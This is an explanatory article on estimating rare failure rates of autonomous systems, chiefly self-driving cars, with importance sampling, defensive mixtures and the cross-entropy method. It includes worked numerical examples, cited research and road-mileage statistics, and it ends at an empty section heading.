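# Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing: estimating rare failures of autonomous systems, from traffic to armed opponents

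## Why can ordinary testing not measure a very small failure rate?

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing are two simulation methods for studying autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, that seldom fail. In importance sampling, testers simulate mostly dangerous scenarios, then correct the results mathematically to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm varies what happens around the system until the system fails, favouring failures that could plausibly occur. Engineers have applied both methods to aircraft collision avoidance software and to cars. They use these methods because running a system many times and counting the failures becomes impractical when the failure rate is very small.

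### One car and one cut-in

Suppose a self-driving car on a motorway has to brake because a slower vehicle moves into the gap ahead of it. The car's driving software is the *system under test*. Testers usually treat it as a black box that takes in sensor readings and puts out steering and braking commands, and they don't need to know how it works inside. A *disturbance* is anything random that the simulator feeds to the system under test, such as the size of the gap, the other vehicle's speed or noise in the radar. A *failure* is an event that the testers define beforehand, here any contact between the two vehicles.

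A disturbance that is harmless alone can cause a collision when combined with another. If the other vehicle holds its speed, the car needs a gap of at least vt + v²/2a, where v is the closing speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs a little over 13 metres, so a cut-in at 20 metres ends safely. If radar noise delays the braking by another 0.7 seconds, the car needs just over 20 metres, and the same cut-in ends in a collision.

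A real scenario has many more variables. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write a scenario's disturbances as a trajectory x, with one entry per time step, and the simulator as a function f that turns x into a trajectory of states f(x). A safety property ψ separates acceptable state trajectories from failures. In their aviation example, ψ forbids near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. If a traffic scenario lasts ten seconds, with ten steps a second and five disturbances per step, x contains 500 numbers.

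Some of these trajectories are common and most are rare. The *base distribution*, p(x), is the assumed probability of each in real use; testers build it from recorded data or expert judgement. The *failure probability* is then the chance that a scenario drawn from the base distribution ends in a failure:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}]

The term in braces equals 1 for a failing scenario and 0 for any other, and E is the average over the base distribution. The failure probability therefore depends on both the car and the traffic. The same software has a higher failure probability among drivers who cut in closely than among patient ones.

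Estimating how often an autonomous car fails is more practical than trying to prove that it never crashes. Formal verification, which attempts such a proof, needs a mathematical model of the system and often cannot handle large systems. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that other drivers can cause a crash whatever the car does, so it is unreasonable to demand safety in every scenario. If a vehicle cuts in three metres ahead at a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the car has a fifth of a second before impact, which is too little time for any braking software to help. Excluding crashes for which the car is not to blame is difficult too, because the list of exceptions keeps growing and people disagree about fault.

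### How many runs a rate requires

Plain Monte Carlo simulation is the direct way to estimate a failure rate. Testers draw N scenarios independently from the base distribution, run each one, and divide the number of failures by N. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true failure probability p.

Any single estimate can still be far off. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p, and the variance of one toss is p(1 − p). The average of N tosses has variance p(1 − p)/N, and its standard error is the square root of that. What matters for a small p is the error in proportion to p, because an error of one in a million is trivial when p is one in ten and ruinous when p is one in a million. Dividing the standard error by p gives the *relative error*:

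relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on Np, the number of failures the testers can expect to see. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, whether they came from a thousand runs or a billion.

Solving the formula for the number of runs gives 1/(p × error²). For a failure probability p of one in a million and a relative error of 10%, that is 100 million runs. If each run covers ten seconds of traffic and the simulator works in real time, one computer needs nearly 32 years. A thousand computers need under twelve days, which a rich company can pay for once, but perhaps not after every change to the software. With only one million runs, the testers would see one failure on average, and they would have about a 37% chance of seeing none and estimating the failure rate as zero.

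### What a clean record is worth

Tests without a failure still limit how high the failure probability is likely to be. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were larger than this, n trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. These trials cannot establish how far below the bound the true value lies.

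| True failure probability or target | Clean runs needed to show that the rate is below it | Runs needed to measure it with 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 100 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | about 10 billion |

Measuring a failure rate takes about thirty times as much testing as bounding it, because a measurement requires enough testing to expect about a hundred failures, while a bound requires only enough to expect three.

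The rule of three holds only for independent draws from the base distribution. The runs of a search algorithm that steers towards failures are not such draws, so the rule does not apply when the search finds none. How sure anyone can be of a system's safety after such a search finds no failures is an open question, according to an overview from the Stanford AI Lab.

### The mileage calculation, then and now

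*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars by treating every mile driven as one trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure that follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

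Kalra and Paddock then dropped the assumption of a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive far enough for 96 deaths to occur. At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. Their 20% is half the width of a 95% interval, which corresponds to a relative error of about 10%. They also noted that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to show how safe they are. Google's fleet at the time had 55 vehicles and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

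Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026, according to Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. Its safety analysis a month earlier covered 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. One company has therefore driven about the 275 million miles that looked impossible in 2016, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has given for its fleet, the 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years. Tesla, whose fleet is younger, reported 10 million robotaxi miles in December 2026, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear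 whether all of them were driven without a human supervisor. Even with no deaths, 10 million miles would only show that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, some 27 times the human rate.

Road miles give good estimates of how often common events happen. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study over roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, which gives a relative error of around 12%.

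The rate of serious injuries is harder to measure. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 220 million miles, and Waymo's public dashboard gives the difference as 47 crashes. These figures imply about 50 expected crashes and about three actual ones. At 95% confidence, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, a fourteenfold range. Even 8.8 crashes would be about 82% fewer than 50, assuming the human benchmark is exact. The data can therefore show that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but the cars' actual rate of such crashes remains poorly known.

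Even a well-measured failure rate describes only the roads the cars have driven. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. A long record on city streets is weak evidence about a freeway with half its lanes closed, because the two settings have different base distributions.

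One objection to the mileage calculation is that it assumes no prior knowledge of the car's safety. A contributor to a system safety mailing list argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (December 2025) that nobody puts a car on the road without good prior reasons to trust it, and that the realistic question is how much the miles add to those reasons. This seems right, and taking those reasons into account can reduce the mileage required. But the conclusion then depends on the prior confidence, which somebody has to justify by other means. The same contributor conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove.

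Developers cannot gather evidence about a weapon the way they can about a taxi. A taxi earns money on each mile it adds to the record, whereas a live missile firing uses up the missile, often destroys a target, and needs a cleared range. If a programme can pay for twenty firings and all of them succeed, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 14%. Showing with the same confidence that the probability is below 1% would take 299 firings without a failure. Twenty firings can expose a gross defect, but they cannot reliably distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in twenty.

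### Three goals for a simulator

Testers turn to simulation because a simulated crash harms nobody and a simulated missile costs almost nothing. But ordinary sampling needs just as many trials in simulation, so testers benefit mainly when they can use a more efficient method than drawing from the base distribution and waiting for failures. The best method depends on the goal, and Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals.

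*Falsification* means finding any disturbance trajectory x for which f(x) violates the safety property. Most runs of a blind search find no violation, so the algorithm usually follows a cost function, such as the smallest distance between the two vehicles, and moves towards scenarios where that distance shrinks. Falsification is good at finding faults that no engineer had thought of. For a car in traffic, however, if the simulator allows the three-metre cut-in, the search will find a collision at once, and the tester learns nothing about how often this happens.

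*Most likely failure analysis*, which includes adaptive stress testing, adds the base distribution to the search by looking for the failing trajectory with the highest density p(x). In the running example, it would skip the hopeless three-metre cut-in if such cut-ins are very rare, and might return an ordinary gap combined with a brief radar lapse. That is more useful to an engineer who has to choose what to repair first.

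*Failure probability estimation* adds up the probabilities of all failing trajectories. The probability of a single failure, even the most likely one, cannot substitute for this total. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of one in ten million, and 5,000 other failures each have a probability of one in a billion. Together, the others are fifty times as probable as the most likely one. Importance sampling estimates the total by drawing runs from a distribution that produces many failures and giving each run an importance weight to correct for the altered sampling.

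The following sections treat these goals separately, because only failure probability estimation yields a rate that can be compared with a human benchmark or a certification limit.

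## How can sampling mostly dangerous scenarios give an unbiased estimate?

Importance sampling comes from the study of radiation shields. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found its usual formula in a June 1949 paper by Herman Kahn of RAND. Kahn and his colleague Gerald Goertzel were in a group that studied how thick shields weaken neutrons and gamma rays. So few particles get through that a simulation of ordinary particle paths records almost none. Kahn and Goertzel simulated the important paths more often and adjusted the count. They first called this "quota sampling" but renamed it in 1950 because statisticians already used that name for something else. Kahn and Mann (1957) described the method for military analysts in *Monte Carlo*, a draft chapter for a book on military planning.

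### The weight of a run

Suppose that one cut-in in a thousand is close, and that the self-driving car collides in a tenth of the close ones and in none of the others. The failure probability is then 1 in 10,000. In a thousand ordinary runs the testers would expect one close cut-in and probably no collision, so they make half of their runs close cut-ins instead. Now they see about 50 collisions in a thousand runs, which is 500 times the true rate, because close cut-ins are 500 times as common in these tests as in traffic. If the testers count each collision as 1/500 of a collision, the 50 collisions add up to 0.1, and dividing by a thousand runs gives 1 in 10,000.

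The altered distribution is the *proposal distribution*, q(x), and the correction is the *importance weight*, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the base distribution. The general identity takes one line:

P_fail = ∫ 1{f(x) violates ψ} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) violates ψ} w(x) q(x) dx = E_q[1{f(x) violates ψ} w(x)]

The middle step multiplies and divides by q(x), which leaves the value unchanged but turns the expression into an average over scenarios drawn from q. The testers therefore draw N scenarios from the proposal, run them, add up the weights of those that fail and divide by N. This estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero for every failing scenario whose base probability is above zero. If the scenario generator never produces a radar lapse, the estimate omits every collision that requires one, and weighting cannot correct the omission.

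The proposal may leave out safe scenarios, since they add nothing to the sum. *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation* (Lam, 2021) includes a student exercise on which proposals can estimate the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 10. A uniform distribution from −20 to 20 breaks the rule because it never produces a value above 20. An exponential distribution satisfies it, although it never produces a negative number.

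The condition requires only that the proposal be able to reach every failure, which could still take more runs than a tester can carry out.

### The ideal proposal

The error in a single estimate depends on how much the weights vary. In the cut-in example, an ordinary cut-in has a weight of about 2, and a close one has a weight of 0.002. If the car collided in one ordinary cut-in, that run would add 20 times as much to the estimate as all 50 collisions in close cut-ins combined.

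Ideally every run would fail and every weight would be the same. One proposal achieves this, the base distribution restricted to failures:

q*(x) = 1{f(x) violates ψ} p(x) / P_fail

Dividing p(x) by q*(x) gives every scenario drawn a weight of P_fail, so a single run would estimate P_fail without error. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, credit the general form of this choice to Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*.

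Testers can't use the ideal proposal directly, because its formula contains P_fail, the number they want to find, and restricting the base distribution to failures requires knowing which scenarios fail. If the system is a black box, they can learn that only by running it. They could draw from q* by running plain Monte Carlo and keeping the failures, but each failure would take 1/P_fail runs on average, and they hoped to avoid that many runs. Lam describes the practical aim as finding a proposal that approximates the ideal one, and warns that a badly chosen proposal can do much worse than plain Monte Carlo.

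### A failure threshold of 4

Suppose a system has a single disturbance X, which follows a standard normal distribution, and fails when X exceeds 4. The failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. By the formula from the previous section, plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

Now let the proposal be a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on 4. About half of the draws fail. The importance weight, the ratio of the two densities, simplifies to w(x) = e^(8 − 4x). A failure at exactly 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and a failure at 5, which is much rarer in reality, has a weight of 0.000006.

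For any proposal, the squared relative error of N runs is

(E_q[1{f(x) violates ψ} w(x)²] / P_fail² − 1) / N

Here the average of the squared weights is e¹⁶ × Q(8), where Q(8) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8. This comes to 5.53 × 10⁻⁹, or 5.51 times P_fail². The squared relative error is therefore 4.51/N, and about 450 runs bring the relative error down to 10%. That is a saving by a factor of 7,000, and it grows as failures become rarer:

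| Failure threshold | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo runs for 10% relative error | Runs with a proposal centred on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 74,000 | 340 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million | 450 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 350 million | 570 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 billion | 690 |

A proposal closer to the ideal does even better. If the testers draw each value as 4 plus an exponential variable with a mean of 0.25, every run fails, the weights are nearly equal, and one run is enough for a relative error of 10%. But they can design such a proposal only because they know that failures start at 4.

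Pushing the proposal too far into the dangerous region makes the estimate worse. When centred on 7, the normal proposal produces failures in almost every run, yet it needs about 36,000 runs for the same precision. Nearly 90% of the true failure probability lies between 4 and 4.5, and this proposal lands there only once in 200 draws. A high count of failures therefore doesn't show that the estimate is good. In *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information*, Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018) derived a bound on the average squared weight for normal disturbances and a convex failure region. The bound grows by a factor of e^(d²) if the centre of the proposal lies a distance d from the most likely failure.

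### A second way to fail

Suppose the system also fails when X falls below −4, which doubles the true failure probability to 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. Testers who know only about the upper region keep the proposal centred on 4. A normal distribution gives every interval some probability, so the support condition still holds and the estimate is still unbiased.

To reach the lower region, however, a draw has to land at least eight standard deviations from the centre of the proposal, which happens about 6 times in 10¹⁶ draws. In 450 runs the testers will see about 225 failures, all above 4. They will report a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an apparent relative error of 10%. This is half the true probability, which lies outside the usual 95% interval of 2.5 to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. With a million runs, the apparent error would fall to 0.2%, but the estimate would still be about half the true value.

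The estimate remains unbiased because of draws below −4, which are so rare that testers would not expect to see one in their lifetimes. Each such draw has a weight of at least 26 billion. If the testers repeated their 450 runs about 3.6 trillion times, they would expect one repetition to contain such a draw, and its estimate of the failure probability would typically be in the tens of millions, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Averaged over all the repetitions, this impossible value makes up for the half of the failure probability that the others miss. Reaching a true relative error of 10% would take about 10¹⁷ runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo, which samples both failure regions equally often, would need 1.6 million.

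Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that this problem is general. In their theorem, the system fails above a threshold γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred on γ. Unless the number of runs grows exponentially with γ, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, and the error calculated from the runs looks small. The missed region can be the more probable one. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the system also fails below −3, and the testers would report about 1/44 of the true failure probability.

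A proposal that covers both regions solves the problem. If the testers draw half of their runs from a normal distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −4, about 450 runs again give a relative error of 10%. In general, a good proposal needs a component for each failure mode, centred on the most likely failure within that mode. These centres are called *dominating points*, and testers of a black box don't know how many there are.

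### Why checks on the weights miss it

Testers often check a weighted sample by its *effective sample size*, which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative. For a failure probability, the calculation uses the weights of the failing runs:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest combined. In the example with one failure region, the 225 or so failures have an effective sample size of about 82. With the second region added, the testers would still calculate about 82, because the formula includes no runs from that region.

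The theory behind the check is sound. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to the χ²-divergence, which measures the mismatch between the target distribution and the proposal, and shows that importance sampling is accurate once the number of runs far exceeds a quantity that depends on this mismatch. That quantity is 5.5 with one failure region and about 10¹⁵ with two, but the testers have to estimate it from their own runs, and they will get about 5.5 in both cases.

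Sample-size requirements based on squared weights can also be too strict, because a few enormous weights can dominate the average squared weight even when a typical estimate is good. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore used another measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a rare failure, this is the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over failures drawn from q*. They showed that a sample size of roughly e raised to this divergence is necessary and sufficient, provided that the logarithms cluster around their average. For plain Monte Carlo, this sample size is 1/P_fail, the expected number of runs to the first failure.

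The proviso fails when the proposal misses a region. In the example with two regions, the logarithm is about 1 for failures above 4 and about 35 for failures below −4. The average is close to 18, which suggests 47 million runs. That is far too few, because it would take more than 10¹⁵ runs to expect even one failure from the lower region. In November 2026, Beh, Flayac and colleagues gave an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. They considered a sequence of problems in which failures may become ever rarer, and proved that the ratio of the estimate to the truth converges to 1 if and only if q*(x)/(N q(x)) shrinks to zero for a typical true failure x. This means N must be much larger than q*/q for nearly all true failures, not just on average. In this example the ratio is above 4 × 10¹⁴ for half of the failures, so the condition gives the right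 order of magnitude, but applying it requires knowing about the lower region.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also criticized the common practice of stopping once the estimated variance falls below a tolerance. They proved that, for any tolerance, there is a number of runs by which this criterion will very probably have been met, however hard the problem is. In one of their examples, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small over a million runs while the actual error was large. They proposed checking what share of the total weight comes from the largest single weight, and they expect this to work in many natural cases. They also gave a counterexample, which has the same problem as the missing failure region. The proposal picks one of N points uniformly, while the target distribution puts slightly more than half of its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that point, all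 weights equal one half, so the check is satisfied even though a quantity whose true value is 1 is estimated as 0.5.

### Mixing in the base distribution

Testers can guard against a badly chosen sampling distribution by drawing some of their runs from the base distribution p. Such a *defensive mixture* has the form q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x), where s is the distribution aimed at known dangers and α is its share of the runs. Since q(x) is never below (1 − α) p(x), no weight p(x)/q(x) can exceed 1/(1 − α). As a result, however badly s is chosen, testers never need more than about 1/(1 − α) times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo to reach the same precision.

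Suppose the testers of the two-region system draw 90% of their runs from the normal distribution centred on 4 and 10% from the base distribution. The largest possible weight falls from many billions to 10. Reaching a relative error of 10% now takes about 8 million runs instead of 10¹⁷, which is still five times as many as plain Monte Carlo needs.

The mixture does not help the testers find the second region, because only the base component reaches it, about once in 316,000 runs. In a test of 5,000 runs, the chance of seeing a failure below −4 is 1.6%, so they will almost certainly still report half the true rate. If they do see one, it adds 0.002 to the estimate, about thirty times the true failure probability. The estimate will then be far too high, but the failure reveals a region they had missed, so they should investigate it rather than discard it as an outlier.

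### Separate runs for fitting and estimating

In practice, testers use earlier runs to choose the proposal q, for example with the cross-entropy method. They should then compute the estimate from new runs, because the identity averages over scenarios drawn from q, and scenarios that helped to shape q are not independent draws from it.

In an extreme case, a first batch of runs contains three failures, and the testers fit a proposal with a narrow spike on each. If they reuse that batch to estimate the failure probability and weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), the weights are almost zero because the density q(x) is enormous at each spike. Narrower spikes lower the estimate further, although the system is no safer. A subtler version of this problem occurs when testers try several proposals and keep the one whose runs show the smallest apparent error. A run with a very large weight increases the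 apparent error, so this choice favours proposals whose runs happened to miss an important region.

Huang and colleagues used separate runs for the search and the estimate. They spread the first batch of runs evenly over the space of disturbances and picked the failing scenario with the highest base density. They then centred a normal proposal on that scenario and estimated the failure probability from a second batch of equal size. In a two-dimensional test, this method needed roughly half as many runs as uniform sampling for the same accuracy, even counting the first batch. Separate runs remove the bias that comes from reusing search runs in the estimate, but if the first batch contains no failure from some region, the second will probably miss that region too.

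### Upper bounds from an enlarged failure set

To address the missing-region problem, Arief and colleagues developed Deep-PrAE, which estimates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. Testers first run the simulator, label each scenario as safe or failing, and construct a set meant to contain every failure, called an *outer approximation*. They then use importance sampling to estimate the base probability of that set. If the set contains every failure, its probability is at least the failure probability.

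To guarantee this from a limited number of runs, the method assumes *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a scenario fails, every scenario at least as extreme in all its disturbances also fails. The braking formula from the previous section has this property, because a car that avoids a collision at a certain gap, closing speed and delay also avoids one with a longer gap, a lower speed and a shorter delay. Each safe run therefore shows that a block of milder scenarios is safe, and the method counts everything outside these blocks as a failure. For the system that fails above 4, a safe run at 3.9 shows that all values from 0 to 3.9 are safe. If other safe runs cover the negative values, the upper bound is 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, about one and a half times the true probability. Without those runs, the testers would have to count all negative values as failures, and the bound would exceed one half.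 Untested regions therefore loosen this bound, whereas they made the earlier estimate falsely low.

The blocks have a jagged outline with many corners, and each corner can require its own component in the proposal. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe scenarios from failures, and adjust its decision threshold until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the proven blocks. An optimisation program then finds the dominating points of the network's failure set, and the proposal gets a component at each. Stage two uses the network instead of the simulator, so its runs take little computation.

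In a two-dimensional test with failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴, the cross-entropy method, limited to a single normal distribution, found only one of the two dominating points. It underestimated the failure probability by about half, while its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Deep-PrAE started from runs of the same proposal and still produced upper and lower bounds that contained the true probability.

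The driving test was less conclusive. A simulated car followed a human-driven one whose driver randomly changed the throttle every four seconds for a minute, so each scenario consisted of 15 random numbers. Arief and colleagues calculated that Deep-PrAE would need 1,000 simulator runs, or about 400 seconds, to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. But nobody knows the true crash rate, so the bound can't be checked against it, and trusting the bound depends on assuming orthogonal monotonicity. The evidence for that assumption is a set of plots of pairs of disturbances from five of the 15 dimensions, and Arief and colleagues describe the task only as close to monotone. The assumption seems even less secure for a camera system, which might misread a slightly tilted sign but correctly read one that is tilted more.

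In a Stanford talk, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) acknowledged further limits, saying that the bound becomes loose when there are many disturbances, that an outer approximation may be hard to guarantee, and that the method is not very useful to someone who needs an accurate rate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) drops the outer approximation and relies on the network's boundary instead. Its estimates were much less conservative, and for a traffic-sign classifier it needed over 600 times fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo. However, this version no longer guarantees an upper bound, so an undetected failure region could again make the estimate too low.

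### A guarantee without assumptions about the failure set

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, took a different route in April 2026. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a system meets its specification, such as the speeds and distances from which a car can still brake in time. Engineers usually calculate such a set from a simplified model, and Dietrich and colleagues wanted to bound how often the real dynamics violate the specification inside it. They draw runs from a defensive mixture, so that no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α), and apply an inequality for bounded random variables. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

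Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where Z is the importance sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The bound holds for any number of runs above one and any shape of the failure set, even if the proposal aims at the wrong place.

They tested it on a cruise control system with a failure probability of 0.8% and a quadrotor drone with a failure probability of about 1.4%. The region they had identified as prone to failure did not contain all of the drone's failures, but the upper bound was still valid. A million runs gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain Monte Carlo and a true value of about 0.0137.

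These failure rates are much higher than the ones that make importance sampling necessary. For rare failures, the last term of the bound dominates, and it doesn't shrink when the proposal improves. In the two-region example, 5,000 runs with α = 0.9 give a 95% upper limit of about 0.017, about 270 times the true failure probability, whereas 5,000 plain runs without a failure would give 0.0006. With α = 0.5, the last term alone means that at least 17 million runs are needed to show that a failure probability is below one in a million, whereas the rule of three requires 3 million plain runs without a failure.

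A sharper inequality could reduce the 17 million, but no proposal can improve on the rule of three without some knowledge of the failure set. Because probabilities must sum to one, a proposal that samples some scenarios more often than the base distribution must sample others less often, and an unknown failure region may lie among those. For any continuous proposal and any small probability p, there is a region with base probability p that the proposal samples no more often than plain Monte Carlo. Ruling out failures there with 95% confidence takes at least 3/p runs. The 450 runs in the first example were enough only because the testers already knew that the system was safe everywhere below 4.

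## How does the cross-entropy method learn where failures lie?

Testers who don't know where a black box fails have to find a good proposal from simulator runs. According to *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, Reuven Rubinstein of the Technion in Haifa introduced a way to do this, the *cross-entropy method*, in 1999. It starts from the base distribution and moves the proposal towards failures over several rounds. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two cars.

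1. Draw scenarios from the current proposal, run them and score them.
2. Keep the worst runs, for example the worst 10%. The score that separates them from the rest is a temporary threshold. If it lies beyond the true failure threshold, use the true threshold instead.
3. Refit the proposal to the kept runs, counting each one in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Repeat these steps until the temporary threshold reaches the true one.
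5. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and estimate the failure probability from it.

Testers need the temporary threshold because the first round will probably contain no failures, which would leave nothing to fit. According to Corso and colleagues, testers usually keep between 1% and 20% of the runs. The search can use far fewer runs per round than the final estimate. For example, Kroese and colleagues suggest 1,000 runs per round and 100,000 for the final estimate.

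### Three rounds for a threshold of 4

Take again the system with one normally distributed disturbance, which fails when that disturbance exceeds 4. The proposal is a normal distribution with a fixed spread of 1, so the search only has to find its centre. With enough runs per round to ignore chance variation, the search goes as follows:

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Worst 10% of runs lie above | Threshold used | New centre |
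|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.755 |
| 2 | 1.755 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4 | 4.23 |

In the first round the proposal is still the base distribution, so every weight is 1 and the new centre is the ordinary average of the values above 1.28. In the second round the proposal produces large values more often than the base distribution does, so a value of 4 has only about a fifth of the weight of a value of 3.1. The weighted average of the kept values is 3.32, whereas their ordinary average would be 3.51. In the third round about a quarter of the runs exceed 4. The testers keep all of these, refit once more and stop.

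In the fresh sample, 59% of runs fail. About 450 runs give a relative error of 10%, the same number as with the proposal centred on 4. If each search round takes 1,000 runs, the whole procedure takes about 3,450, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

### What the refit minimises

The weighted average follows from a general objective. Testers look for the closest match to the ideal proposal q* within a family of simpler distributions q_θ, where θ stands for adjustable numbers such as the centre. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of mismatch as in the previous section:

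D(q*, q_θ) = ∫ q*(x) log(q*(x)/q_θ(x)) dx

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives one term that does not depend on θ and another, −∫ q*(x) log q_θ(x) dx, which is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name. Since q*(x) is proportional to p(x) for failures and zero elsewhere, minimising this term means maximising the average of log q_θ(x) over failures in the base distribution. Testers estimate that average from the current round:

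(1/N) Σ 1{x_i is kept} w(x_i) log q_θ(x_i)

For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the centre that maximises this sum is the weighted average of the kept values.

Testers could instead minimise the variance of the final estimate directly. Kroese and colleagues note that this is generally hard, whereas the cross-entropy objective gives simple formulas for many common distributions. In the example, the centre with the smallest variance is about 4.12, and using it would save less than 1% of the runs.

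With several disturbances, the refit also shows which ones matter. Kroese and colleagues considered a project with ten activities, each lasting a random time with an average of 1. The activities form five overlapping paths, and the project takes as long as the longest path. They estimated the probability that the project takes more than 20. Over five rounds, the temporary threshold rose from 7 to 20, and the proposal raised the averages of three activities that lie on several paths to about 4. It raised another's average only to 1.2, because that activity lies only on a two-step path, which rarely causes the delay. A million fresh runs then gave a probability of 1.72 in a million with a relative error of 2%. A million plain runs typically gave about 3 in a million with a relative error of 60%.

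### Cut-ins recorded in Michigan

According to Corso and colleagues, Kim and Kochenderfer applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance in 2016, using proposals simple enough to refit with a formula. Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied it to cut-ins in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016). They started with 403,581 lane changes recorded by instrumented cars around Ann Arbor. In about 174,000 of them, the car behind was closing in on the vehicle that had moved in front of it. They used these cases to build a base distribution for three disturbances: the other vehicle's speed, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The system under test was a simulated car with cruise control and an approximate model of a 2011 Volvo's emergency braking.

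The search mainly shortened the gaps to produce conflicts, in which the car comes within a set distance of the other vehicle. To produce crashes, it mainly shortened the time to collision, which triggers the emergency brakes.

Zhao and colleagues reported that their tests were about 2,770 times faster than ordinary driving for conflicts, 11,700 times for crashes and 18,600 times for moderate-to-fatal injuries. These are ratios of miles, and much of the gain comes from leaving out the driving between cut-ins. Cars in the data met a cut-in of this kind every 7.6 miles, while a simulated one lasted about 0.045 miles, so simulating only the cut-ins makes the test about 170 times shorter. For conflicts, importance sampling adds a further factor of 16, because it needed 364 runs and plain simulation needed 5,900. Counting the search, which took at least another 1,000 runs, reduces that factor to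 about four. Crashes and injuries are rarer, and dividing their ratios by the same 170 suggests that importance sampling contributed factors of roughly 70 and 110.

### Six vehicles on Interstate 80

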